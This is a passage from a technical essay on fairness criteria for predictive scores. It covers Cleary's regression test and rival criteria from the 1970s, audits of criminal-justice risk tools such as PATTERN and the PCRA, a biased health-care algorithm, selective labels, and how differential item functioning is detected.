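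Careless scores can also be calibrated. If the lender gave every member of group A a score of 0.5 and every member of group B a score of 0.32, the scores would be calibrated in both groups, even though the lender ignored everything about its applicants except their group.

### Rival criteria from the 1970s

Testing specialists had met this conflict more than forty years earlier. Thorndike objected in 1971 that discussions of fairness had assumed a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased outcome measure. His criterion requires each group's acceptance rate to be proportional to its success rate. The lender fails it because it approves 50 applicants in group A, where 50 would repay, but only 20 in group B, where 32 would repay.

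In *Bias in Selection*, Nancy Cole of the American College Testing Program required that applicants who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group. The lender fails this criterion too, because it selects 80 percent of such applicants in one group and 50 percent in the other. In 1973 Robert Linn described, but did not recommend, a criterion that requires the people selected to have the same success rate in every group. The lender meets it, because 80 percent of the people it selects in each group succeed.

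Machine learning researchers later reinvented these criteria under new names. Cole's criterion is now called *equal opportunity*, which requires equal true positive rates. *Predictive equality* requires only equal false positive rates. Linn's criterion is now called *predictive parity*. *Equalized odds* requires both error rates to be equal, which is separation applied to a decision. Hutchinson and Mitchell label equalized odds "sufficiency" at one point in their text, but their table of criteria correctly lists it under separation.

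Cole calculated what the criteria would mean for 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places. In one case, both groups had the same regression line, but minority applicants averaged one standard deviation lower on the test. About 31 percent of them could succeed, compared with 50 percent of majority applicants.

| Criterion | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
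|---|---|---|
| Cleary (highest predicted outcomes) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Independence | 20% | 20% |

This test is unbiased by Cleary's definition, but the number of minority applicants selected depends almost entirely on which criterion the institution adopts. In another of Cole's cases, the regression lines differed, and selection by predicted outcome admitted no minority applicants, although about 16 percent of them could have succeeded.

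Cole's main argument was about who should bear the consequences of a poor test. When a test predicts badly for one group, that group's regression line is flatter, so few of its members have a high predicted outcome, and an institution that selects by predicted outcome rejects nearly all of them. Cole's criterion requires the institution to select more of them, which gives it a reason to find a better test. In these examples, the expected success rate of those selected fell moderately. The two largest drops were from 88 to 81 percent and from 81 to 75 percent.

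Thorndike's and Cole's criteria are difficult to apply in practice because both usually require a different cutoff for each group. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned race-norming, the practice of ranking people's employment test scores only against those of others of the same race. Another weakness of Thorndike's criterion is that an employer could satisfy it by drawing lots within each group in the right proportions.

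### Predicting the score from the outcome

Thorndike also mentioned the *converse regression*, which Cleary had ignored. It predicts the score from the outcome, so it compares the scores of people who were equally successful. It is related to separation in the same way that Cleary's regression is related to sufficiency.

The two regressions can give very different answers. In Cole's case of identical lines, the correlation between score and outcome was 0.5 within each group, and Cleary's regression shows no bias. But minority applicants who performed exactly as well as majority applicants had scored, on average, three quarters of a standard deviation lower. In general, if the groups share one line for predicting the outcome, have the same correlation r and differ by d in average score, the gap among people with equal outcomes is

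d × (1 − r²)

The gap disappears only when d is 0 or the correlation is perfect. These are the same exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found, because groups that share a regression line and have equal average scores also have equal average outcomes. Imperfect prediction is enough to produce the gap, so the gap alone does not show that the test measures anyone wrongly.

In 1971, Richard Darlington wrote each criterion as a requirement on ρ(GR), the correlation between group and score. The requirement depends on ρ(GY), the correlation between group and outcome, and ρ(RY), the correlation between score and outcome. The last column of the table is based on assumed values of 0.2 for ρ(GY) and 0.5 for ρ(RY).

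| Criterion | Required ρ(GR) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | ρ(GY) / ρ(RY) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike | ρ(GY) | 0.2 |
| No group difference in the converse regression | ρ(GY) × ρ(RY) | 0.1 |
| Independence | 0 | 0 |

The first three of Darlington's requirements agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. Darlington found these exceptions for correlations, and they reappeared in 2016. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that his conditions match sufficiency and separation exactly only under normal distributions, because variables can otherwise be uncorrelated without being independent.

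Under the formula for Cleary's criterion, the worse a test predicts, the more strongly its scores must be related to group to meet the criterion. If ρ(RY) in the example fell below 0.2, the required correlation would exceed 1, and no test could pass. An employer who replaces a good test with a worse one that has the same group gap will therefore tend to overpredict the lower-scoring group's performance. Unreliable scores produce spurious intercept differences in the same way.

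### An ethical choice

John Hunter and Frank Schmidt argued in 1976 that choosing among conflicting criteria is an ethical decision that cannot be made with statistics. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Hunter and Schmidt connected the criteria to theories of individualism and proportional representation. People who think each applicant should be judged on the best available prediction will favor Cleary's criterion, while those who think groups are entitled to a share of the places will favor a criterion closer to independence. Darlington wanted institutions to express the value they put on selecting minority applicants in outcome points and add those points to the applicants' predicted outcomes. In Cole's case of identical lines, an institution that added a bonus of half a standard deviation would select 20 percent of each group.

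Machine learning researchers have come to the same view. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, "Any definition of fairness necessarily encodes social goals." They add that a model can satisfy a fairness definition among the people it scores even if the process that selected those people, such as policing, was unfair.

Hunter and Schmidt's argument is convincing about the choice of criterion, but Cleary's question, whether people with equal scores have equal outcomes, is still one of fact rather than values. The answer is useful whichever criterion an institution prefers. Cole's procedure, for example, sets cutoffs from the relation between score and outcome in each group, so an institution that gets this relation wrong for one group will set the wrong cutoff.

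### Multicalibration

Learned models often pass a calibration check by group without any special effort. *Classification* gives the example of a standard model trained to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its predictions were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Training pushes a model toward the average outcome for people with given features, which produces calibration by group if the features reveal group membership. Passing the check on the outcome the model was trained to predict is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The check is more informative when the features do not reveal group membership, or when the auditor tests the model on a different population or outcome.

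Checking a few large groups can also miss errors in smaller ones. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated in every one of a large collection of groups, which may overlap, such as all combinations of age, sex and region. This resembles applying Cleary's test to many groups, because if the predictor is approximately calibrated in both group A and group B, their regression lines must be nearly equal. *Multiaccuracy* extends the correct-average condition to many groups, requiring only that the average error be close to zero in each.

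Developers usually reach multicalibration with a program that searches for the group with the worst calibration error, adjusts that group's predictions, and repeats until every error is within a set tolerance. Recent papers describe several limits. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the number of combined groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes (ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations), and that the guarantee covers only groups specified in advance or flagged by the search. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) distinguishes the patterns that an auditor searches from those for which the final predictor is calibrated, which earlier work often treated as the same.

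One common measure understates errors in small groups because it multiplies each group's error by its share of the population. A 20-point error in a group that makes up 1 percent of the population counts as only 0.2 points. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the worst group's error without that weighting. Few employers could supply enough data for the guarantees, which typically need tens or even hundreds of thousands of cases according to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025).

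A more modest approach is to test a limited number of groups and report the uncertainty. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort people into "pockets" whose features predict the outcome in similar ways. They learn the pockets from one sample, then use another to estimate each pocket's average prediction error and the difference in that error between two demographic groups. This separates errors the model makes about everyone in the pockets where a group is concentrated from errors it makes about that group in particular, which an overall comparison mixes together. In simulations with an error planted for one group, the method located the error better than the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did worse than a method based on the model's own errors when the planted error was unrelated to the outcome.

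### What the regression form adds

A test of sufficiency can show that outcomes differ by group among people with equal scores, and a pair of error rates describes decisions at one cutoff. Regression also shows the direction of the prediction error, its size in units of the outcome, and where on the score scale it occurs.

Suppose the lender's program is calibrated in group A, but the true repayment rate in group B is 0.10 + 0.90R. The program underpredicts repayment in group B by 8 percentage points at a score of 0.2 and by 2 points at 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.5, the error changes no decisions at either score, because group B applicants who score 0.2 have a 28 percent chance of repaying, which is still below the cutoff. A lender with a cutoff of 0.25 would wrongly refuse all of them.

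A plot of actual against predicted outcomes for each group gives the same information without assuming a straight line, but it needs enough people at every score. Regression combines evidence from the whole scale, which helps when one group is small, but if both groups follow the same curve, fitting straight lines can produce a false group difference. An auditor with enough data should draw the plot first, then use the regression to estimate the size of any gap and its margin of error.

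## Cleary tests of tools in use, and biased or missing outcomes

American courts, prisons and probation offices use risk scores to predict who will be arrested again, and researchers have run Cleary's test on several of these scores. Overpredicting a college applicant's grades helps the applicant, but overpredicting a person's risk of rearrest may lead to closer supervision or more time in prison.

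### The PCRA

Federal probation officers fill in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) when someone begins supervision in the community. Its 15 items add up to a maximum of 18 points, half from criminal history and the rest from education and work, social networks, substance abuse and attitudes. Officers use the score to decide how closely to supervise a person and what services to offer. Its developers did not design it for sentencing.

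Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, matched each Black person under supervision to a White person of the same age, sex and type of offense, and followed their arrest records for at least a year. The sample size is 34,794 in the abstract but 33,074 after matching in the method section. Skeem and Lowenkamp compared the usual sequence of logistic regression models and required a significance level of .001 because the sample was so large.

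For violent arrests, the intercepts differed but the slopes did not. Among people the PCRA classed as moderate risk, 16 percent of Black people and 14 percent of White people had a violent arrest, so the tool slightly overpredicted violence by White people. For arrests of any kind, neither the slope nor the intercept difference met the threshold. Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded there was little evidence of predictive bias.

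For arrests of any kind, the slope difference narrowly missed significance at the .001 level, with a test statistic of 10.64 against a threshold of 10.83. It was significant at that level in a second analysis that allowed for different lengths of follow-up. The difference was small in both analyses.

The matching is a more serious limitation. It helps to isolate the effect of race, but probation officers score everybody, not only matched pairs. In the full sample of 48,475, White people had 26 percent lower odds of a violent arrest than Black people with the same score, and 19 percent lower odds of any arrest. The slopes for any arrest also differed, by an odds ratio of 1.04 per point. Skeem and Lowenkamp call this difference trivial, but it compounds to a factor of about 2 over 18 points. An auditor who wants to know whether the same score corresponds to the same risk of arrest for both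 groups in practice should rely on these unmatched results. They suggest a modest bias against White people, whereas critics of risk assessment had predicted a different bias.

Black people scored higher on the PCRA than White people, averaging 7.37 points to 6.23 in the matched sample, a gap of 0.34 standard deviations (0.56 before matching). About two thirds of the gap came from criminal history, which some legal scholars call a stand-in for race. Yet of the PCRA's five parts, only criminal history had the same intercept for both groups. The others tended to overpredict arrests of White people. Dropping criminal history would therefore narrow the score gap but could make the predictive bias worse.

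### PATTERN

The Federal Bureau of Prisons scores prisoners with the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), which Congress required in the First Step Act of 2018. Men and women have separate scales for *general recidivism* (any return to federal custody or any rearrest within three years, apart from minor traffic offenses) and for violent rearrest. The tool adds and subtracts points for 15 items. On the general recidivism scale for men, being under 26 adds 35 points, a long criminal history adds up to 40, and completing more than ten programs subtracts 12.

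The score affects when people leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit toward early release or transfer for every 30 days in good standing. Those who stay in the two lower risk categories on both of their scales earn 15 days. Prisoners in the higher categories must also petition the warden before they can use their credits.

The act requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year, including its racial and ethnic neutrality. The department's consultants fit the same four models as Skeem and Lowenkamp, with White people as the reference group. They report each result as an average marginal effect, here the difference in the probability of recidivism between members of a group and White people with the same score. The table shows these differences in percentage points for the general scales. A negative value means the group reoffended less often than White people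 with the same scores, so the tool overpredicted the group's risk relative to White people.

| Fiscal year of release | Black men | Hispanic men | Native American men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | −0.5 | −2.1 | +13.7 | −5.8 |
| 2016 | −2.1 | −3.6 | +15.3 | −7.1 |
| 2017 | −3.0 | −3.2 | +14.1 | −6.4 |
| 2018 | −5.0 | −6.0 | +11.4 | −6.9 |
| 2019 | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −7.9 |

The first three rows come from a December 2021 review on the Office of Justice Programs website, the fourth from the office's March 2023 review, and the last from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which covers 40,293 people. All the figures are statistically significant except the first one for Black men.

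The violent scale for men errs in the other direction. In every review, Black men were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be rearrested for a violent offense than White men with the same score. The two errors do not cancel out, because a prisoner needs a low category on both scales to earn the extra credit. A Black man whose general score is too high loses the credit even if his violent score is too low.

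Averages over the whole scale also understate the error at the boundary between risk levels, where it matters most. On the general scale for women, Black women released in 2014–15 were on average 6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than White women with equal scores, but the gap was about 10 points at the boundary between low and medium risk (44 percent for Black women and 54 percent for White women).

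The errors are mostly intercept differences. In the 2021 review, only 9 of 48 tests for a slope difference were significant, and those differences were small. Parallel lines are easy to correct in principle, because an auditor can divide the intercept difference by the slope to find the score adjustment that would remove the error. For men released in 2014–15, the consultants would have had to subtract 1.4 points from Black men's scores, 3.4 from Hispanic men's and 13.5 from Asian men's, and add 15.2 to Native American men's. But a government that adjusts scores by race would face a constitutional challenge on equal protection grounds. The consultants also tried changing the weights of individual items. This reduced the error for some groups but could increase it for others, since the tool overpredicts some groups and underpredicts others.

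The error for Black men grew even though the tool did not change. Prison staff were not yet using PATTERN when these people left prison, and the consultants calculated the scores afterward from old records, using the same version each time. Average scores on the general scale were nearly the same for people released in 2018 and 2019, in both groups. But the three-year recidivism rate fell from 53.5 to 50.0 percent for Black men, and only from 44.5 to 43.2 percent for White men. The National Institute of Justice suggests that changing arrest rates may be part of the explanation. They can't be all of it, because the tool already overpredicted Black women's risk in the data its developers used to build it.

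The August 2024 review is the latest known. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls it the most recent, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists no later one. The next review was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020. They are the first whose scores could have changed their release dates, so the tool may have influenced the outcomes that the consultants will use to judge it.

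### COMPAS, a pretrial tool and a learned model

COMPAS, a commercial risk score that informed pretrial release decisions in Broward County, Florida, became the subject of a well-known dispute. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants without a new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of White defendants as higher risk. Other researchers replied with Cleary-type tests, which, according to the Office of Justice Programs, showed that COMPAS predicted recidivism similarly for both groups. The two findings are compatible because a calibrated score produces unequal error rates when groups have different rates of rearrest.

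PATTERN is harder to defend than COMPAS. Among men released in 2019 who did not reoffend, its general scale had put 41 percent of Black men and 19 percent of White men in the higher risk categories. The Justice Department can attribute only some of this gap to different base rates, because PATTERN also fails Cleary's test. The 2021 review also reports some differential prediction for the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that researchers tested in Kentucky.

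These tools add up points, much as a test does. Audits of learned models more often check calibration by group, which is a stricter version of Cleary's test. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025) did this for a model that won a 2020 competition to detect melanoma in photographs. It compared predicted and actual rates of melanoma by sex, age and skin tone, both on the competition's images and on images from a separate clinical study. The leading models ranked lesions by risk well but often overestimated the risk on new data. A developer who checks calibration only on data like the training data would miss this error.

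### When arrests misstate offending

All the results on risk scores assume that arrest records accurately reflect people's behavior. The main objection to Cleary's test is to this kind of assumption, and it applies wherever the people who record an outcome may treat groups differently. Police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily than others and have wide discretion over drug and public-order offenses, which often have no victim to report them. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than White people for the same conduct, equal arrest rates do not mean equal rates of offending.

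Suppose 40 percent of the people with a certain risk score commit a new offense, in both group A and group B. Police arrest half of the offenders in group A and three quarters of those in group B, so the recorded rearrest rate is 20 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B. Cleary's test then indicates that the tool underpredicts group B's risk. An agency that adjusts for this apparent error will raise the scores of people in group B, who were no more likely to offend than people in group A with the same score.

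The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If only 27 percent of group B's members at that score reoffend, and three quarters of those reoffenders are recorded, group B's recorded rate is about 20 percent, the same as group A's. The tool then passes Cleary's test even though it substantially overpredicts group B's offending.

Unequal policing can produce differences in both slope and intercept. If the true probability of offending is c0 + c1X and police arrest a share a of offenders, the recorded line is

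a × c0 + a × c1X

A group with a larger a has a higher and steeper line. If police also arrest a share f of those who did nothing, the probability of arrest becomes f plus (a − f) times the probability of offending, which raises the line at the low end and flattens it.

The likely direction of the bias can help to interpret a result. If police arrest Black men more readily, the 6.6-point overprediction on PATTERN's general scale understates how far the tool overpredicts their offending relative to White men's. The underprediction on the violent scale is ambiguous, because the same bias could produce it. At a score where 18 percent of White men are rearrested for a violent offense, a gap of 4.9 points could arise without any difference in behavior if a violent act by a Black man were about 27 percent more likely to lead to an arrest.

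Skeem and Lowenkamp rely on arrests for violent crimes, which they regard as the least biased outcome available. They argue that police have less discretion over violent crimes than over victimless ones such as drug use. About 60 percent of robbery victims describe their attackers as Black, which roughly matches the arrest figures, and surveys in which people report their own offenses show similar racial differences for serious violence.

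This is good evidence about robbery, but "violent arrest" covers different offenses in different studies. The PCRA study counted homicide, kidnapping, sexual assault, robbery and assault. PATTERN's definition also includes weapons offenses. Police often find illegal guns by stopping and searching people, so these arrests depend on whom they choose to search. PATTERN's violent scale is therefore more exposed to biased policing than the PCRA results suggest. Violent arrests are also rare (7 percent of the matched PCRA sample had one). A tool may predict them without bias but mispredict the more common arrests that can also send people back to prison.

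Skeem and Lowenkamp also consider whether biased criminal records might be predicting biased future arrests. They reject this because criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well for both groups, the rest of the PCRA improves the prediction, and similar tools predict offenses that people report themselves. The first reason is unconvincing, because police who treated a group the same way before and after the assessment could produce the same pattern. The second shows that criminal history is not the only useful predictor, but the outcome is still an arrest. Only the third compares scores with something other than official records, and that evidence comes from tools other than the PCRA.

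Another possible outcome is reconviction. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect conviction data for PATTERN, but GAO reported in January 2026 that it was too soon to tell whether the data would be usable. Convictions would exclude arrests that prosecutors dropped for lack of evidence. But they would also depend on the decisions of prosecutors, judges and juries, and they would still miss every crime that police never solved. An auditor who has both outcomes should run the test on each. If the results agree, bias in the step from arrest to conviction probably did not produce them. Bias in who gets arrested affects both outcomes, so agreement would not rule it out.

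Missing records can also distort the score itself. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national police database. A Native American prisoner's earlier arrests may therefore be missing from the criminal history items, which would lower the score and could help explain why PATTERN underpredicts this group's risk by more than 10 points. The consultants who raised this possibility also suggested that Native Americans in federal prison may differ from other federal prisoners in ways the items do not capture, because federal courts handle serious crimes on reservations that state courts would handle elsewhere.

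Outcomes can also be biased when the people who record them know the score. Probation officers see the PCRA result and can recommend sending someone back to prison for breaking the terms of supervision. An officer who watches high scorers more closely will catch more of their violations, which makes the score look more accurate than it is. Psychometricians call this *criterion contamination*. Skeem and Lowenkamp excluded such violations from their main outcomes for this reason, although they found no significant racial difference when they included them.

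### The health-care algorithm

The best-known case of a misleading outcome is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in *Science* in 2019 by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan. They examined a commercial program that helped American hospitals and insurers choose patients for "care management", which offers people with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and additional appointments.

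The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, using a year of insurance claims that included diagnoses, prescriptions and past costs but not race. Cost seemed a reasonable choice because sick people need more treatment and insurers record every payment. At the hospital in the study, the program automatically identified patients for care management if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

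Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with equal scores went on to have nearly the same costs, so the program came close to passing Cleary's test on cost, the outcome its developers had chosen.

The result was very different when they used health as the outcome. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26 percent. Diagnoses are not a perfect measure of health either, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the researchers also looked at measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Black patients had worse results than White patients with the same score.

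Both findings can be true because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less to treat than equally ill white patients. Poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and the researchers also discuss evidence that doctors treat Black patients differently and that many Black patients distrust the health system. The program correctly predicted that these patients would cost less, but the hospital treated low predicted spending as a sign of good health.

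The effect on access to care was large. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients the program automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

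Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. In October 2019, New York State's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, and demanded that it investigate and correct the problem.

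The case shows why an auditor should ask what a decision is for before running Cleary's test. An insurer forecasting next year's budget needs predictions of cost, and for that purpose the program worked equally well for both groups. A hospital looking for its sickest patients needs predictions of illness. The repair was possible because the hospital's records also contained an outcome closer to illness, whereas prison officials have no comparable record of crimes that never led to an arrest.

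### Outcomes that nobody observes

The hospital had a cost for every patient, but a lender learns whether people repay only if it approves their loans. A supervisor can rate only the clerks the company hired, a laboratory can test a mole for melanoma only after a doctor removes it, and a defendant held in jail has little opportunity to commit a new offense outside. Machine learning researchers call outcomes *selective labels* when earlier decisions determine which ones are recorded. Psychometricians encountered the same problem much earlier and called it range restriction.

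The least harmful case is selection by the score alone. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 60. Borrowers with a score of 70 are then representative of all applicants with that score, so the average outcome at 70 is correct. If the relation between score and outcome is a straight line, selection does not change its slope or intercept, but it does change the correlation. If the correlation is .50 among all applicants and selection halves the standard deviation of the scores, the correlation among borrowers falls to about .28. If selection narrows the range more for one group than for another, an auditor who compares correlations may conclude that the score predicts worse for that group, even though the two regression lines are identical. This is another reason to compare regression lines, as Cleary did.

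Selection by score still causes two problems. The auditor has no evidence about people who scored below 60, whom the lender refused, and can only assume that the line continues there. Estimates of the slope also become less precise, which makes it easier to miss a real difference between groups. When the spread of scores is halved, the auditor needs four times as many people to estimate a slope equally well.

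Selection on information other than the score distorts the test more. Loan officers may talk to applicants, and employers usually interview people after testing them. Suppose that at every score, half of the applicants in each group have steady jobs, but the lender's file does not record this. Sixty percent of applicants who score 40 would repay, including 80 percent of those with steady jobs and 40 percent of the others. Ninety percent of those who score 80 would repay. These rates are the same for groups A and B. The officer approves everyone who scores 80. At a score of 40, the officer approves everyone in group A but only those with steady jobs in group B.

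| | Repayment rate at score 40 | Repayment rate at score 80 | Slope (percentage points per score point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, either group | 60% | 90% | 0.75 |
| Borrowers in group A | 60% | 90% | 0.75 |
| Borrowers in group B | 80% | 90% | 0.25 |

An auditor with data only on borrowers would find a large slope difference and conclude that the score underpredicts repayment for low scorers in group B. Neither is true of the applicants as a whole. The auditor would have detected a real injustice, the officer's higher standard for group B, but wrongly attributed it to the score. If the lender used the results to retrain its program, the new program would be too optimistic about group B applicants without steady jobs.

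Selection can also hide bias. In a variant of the example, at a score of 40, only 60 percent of group B's applicants with steady jobs would repay, and 20 percent of the others would, for an average of 40 percent. Group B's borrowers with that score then repay at a rate of 60 percent, the same as group A's. Cleary's test on the borrowers finds no bias at that score, even though the score overpredicts repayment by group B's applicants by 20 points relative to group A's.

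PATTERN's reviews have less of this problem, because most federal prisoners eventually leave prison and the consultants can follow nearly everyone who does. They left out people who died within three years, people whom another authority was waiting to take into custody, and about 6 percent of the rest, mostly people who had entered prison before September 2006. Pretrial tools are much more vulnerable to it, because a judge who detains a defendant has usually considered facts that are not in the score, just as the loan officer did.

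### What the corrections assume

Researchers have several ways to correct for missing outcomes, and each one replaces the missing data with an assumption.

The oldest is a formula for range restriction. If r is the correlation among the people selected, and U is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by that among the people selected, the estimated correlation for all applicants is

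rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

With r = .28 and U = 2, the formula gives the original .50. It assumes that the institution selected people by the score alone, that the relation between score and outcome is a straight line, and that outcomes scatter equally around that line at every score. An employer that also used interviews violates the first assumption. More complex formulas allow for selection on a second variable, but they need data on that variable or a further assumption about it. The conflicting conclusions about whether aptitude tests underpredict Hispanic workers' performance came partly from different choices about this correction.

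Another method gives more weight to borrowers who resemble the people the lender refused. If the lender approved one in four applicants of a certain kind, each of those borrowers counts four times. This works if the file contains everything that affected both approval and repayment, and if applicants of every kind had some chance of approval. Neither condition holds in the example. The file does not record steady jobs, and even if it did, the officer approved nobody in group B who had a score of 40 and no steady job, so the file contains no such borrowers to weight.

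The economist James Heckman proposed a method in the 1970s that allows for unrecorded influences. It models approval and repayment together, and estimates how strongly the unrecorded reasons for approval are related to repayment. In its standard form, it assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a joint normal distribution. To be reliable, it also needs a variable that affects approval but not repayment. If a lender assigns applicants to loan officers at random, the officer's strictness can serve as that variable, as can a judge's strictness when courts assign cases at random. Without such a variable, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution, which nobody can check.

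A lender can avoid most of these assumptions by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Their repayment rates show directly how the score performs below the cutoff. The lender will lose money on some of these loans, and the sample must be large enough to compare groups. The method is harder to justify in a hospital, which would have to perform unnecessary biopsies, or in a court, which would have to release defendants the judge considers dangerous.

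When none of this is possible, an auditor can calculate the most extreme results that the missing outcomes would allow. In the first version of the loan example, the officer refused half of group B's applicants with a score of 40, and 80 percent of the other half repaid. Group B's true repayment rate at that score is 40 percent if all the refused applicants would have defaulted, and 90 percent if all would have repaid. Group A's rate of 60 percent lies between the two, so the auditor cannot tell from the data whether the score is biased against group B, in its favor, or not at all. The range narrows as the share of refused applicants falls. Reporting it alongside the regression makes clear how much the result depends on an assumption about the refused applicants.

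## Differential item functioning and how it is detected

Cleary's test needs data on an outcome, which may be biased or missing for everyone an institution turned away. An auditor can check for differential item functioning (DIF) without outcome data, using only people's answers to each question and their group membership. A test maker can therefore run the check on a trial version before the test has affected anybody.

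In symbols, if θ (theta) stands for a person's level of the construct, a right-or-wrong question shows DIF when

P(correct | θ, reference group) ≠ P(correct | θ, focal group) for at least one value of θ

On a rating scale, the auditor compares average responses instead. If no item shows DIF, the test satisfies *measurement invariance*, meaning that scores depend on the construct in the same way in every group.

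### DIF and differences in pass rates

Two groups can have different pass rates on a question that has no DIF. Suppose that in both groups, 40 percent of low-ability people and 80 percent of high-ability people answer a question correctly. If three quarters of the reference group but only a quarter of the focal group have high ability, the pass rates are 70 and 50 percent. The question has no DIF, and the whole gap comes from the groups' difference in ability, which psychometricians call *impact*.

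DIF can also be present when both groups answer a question correctly at the same rate. Suppose the question is harder for the focal group, whose success rates are 30 percent at low ability and 70 percent at high ability. If half of the reference group and three quarters of the focal group have high ability, 60 percent of each group will answer correctly.

Public arguments about test questions often rest on pass rates. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) describes an SAT mathematics question from the 1980s about basketball. About 27 percent more boys than girls answered it correctly, the largest sex difference on the test. Suk and Lyu treat the question as a case of DIF because boys and girls generally do about equally well in algebra. Their guess is reasonable, but the figure does not compare boys and girls of equal ability.

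### Uniform and nonuniform DIF

A test question can be graphed as a curve, with ability on the horizontal axis and the chance of a correct answer on the vertical axis. For most questions the curve is S-shaped, low on the left, steepest in the middle and nearly flat at the top. If a question has no differential item functioning (DIF), both groups have the same curve.

In *uniform DIF*, the focal group's curve has the same shape but lies further to the right, so its members need more ability to have the same chance of success. The ratio between the two groups' odds is the same at every ability level, but the gap in percentage points narrows at both ends of the scale, where nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds.

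In *nonuniform DIF*, one curve is steeper than the other. The curves often cross, so the question favors one group among weaker test takers and the other group among stronger ones.

DIF is uniform when one group has an advantage and the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every level of ability. *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Suk and Han, 2023), which adapts DIF to algorithms, describes uniform DIF slightly too broadly, as an advantage for one group at every level. If the reference group's odds of answering a question correctly are 1.2 times the focal group's among weak test takers and 3 times among strong ones, the question always favors the reference group, but the DIF is nonuniform.

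### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised their test in 1959 for research on disease. Holland and Thayer applied it to test questions in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (1986). The auditor sorts people into bands by total score, compares the groups within each band, and combines the results.

For example, applicants must give a batting average to answer question 17 of the clerks' test. The reference group is applicants who grew up in the United States, and the focal group is applicants who grew up in countries without baseball. In this example, there are two score bands, with 100 people from each group in each band.

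| Score band | Reference group: correct / wrong | Focal group: correct / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 60 | 30 / 70 | 1.56 |
| High | 80 / 20 | 70 / 30 | 1.71 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the common odds ratio. In each band, multiply the reference group's correct answers by the focal group's wrong answers and divide by the number of people in the band. Add up the results. Do the same with the reference group's wrong answers and the focal group's correct answers, then divide the first sum by the second:

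   (40 × 70/200 + 80 × 30/200) / (60 × 30/200 + 20 × 70/200) = 26/16 = 1.625

2. Convert it to the scale on which ETS, Cleary's old employer, measures the difficulty of questions. The result, *delta*, is −2.35 times the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, here −1.14. A negative value means the question is harder for the focal group.

3. Test for significance. If group made no difference, the reference group would be expected to have half of the correct answers in each band, 35 + 75 = 110 in all. It actually has 120. The variance of its count in a band is the product of the two group sizes, the number of correct answers and the number of wrong answers, divided by N²(N − 1), where N is the number of people in the band. This gives 11.43 for the low band and 9.42 for the high band. The chi-square statistic, with a correction of 0.5 because counts are whole numbers, is

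   (|120 − 110| − 0.5)² / (11.43 + 9.42) = 4.3

The statistic exceeds 3.84, the threshold at the 5 percent level, so the difference is significant.

Odds ratios are hard to picture, and ETS has also used a simpler measure, which Dorans and Holland (1992) call standardization in *DIF Detection and Description*. It averages the gap between the groups in the percentage of correct answers across score levels, giving more weight to the levels where more of the focal group scored. For question 17, the gap is 10 percentage points.

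Two bands are enough to show the arithmetic, but an actual analysis usually uses a separate band for each total score. Within a wide band, one group may still have higher total scores than the other, and the auditor could mistake that difference for DIF.

### The A, B and C categories

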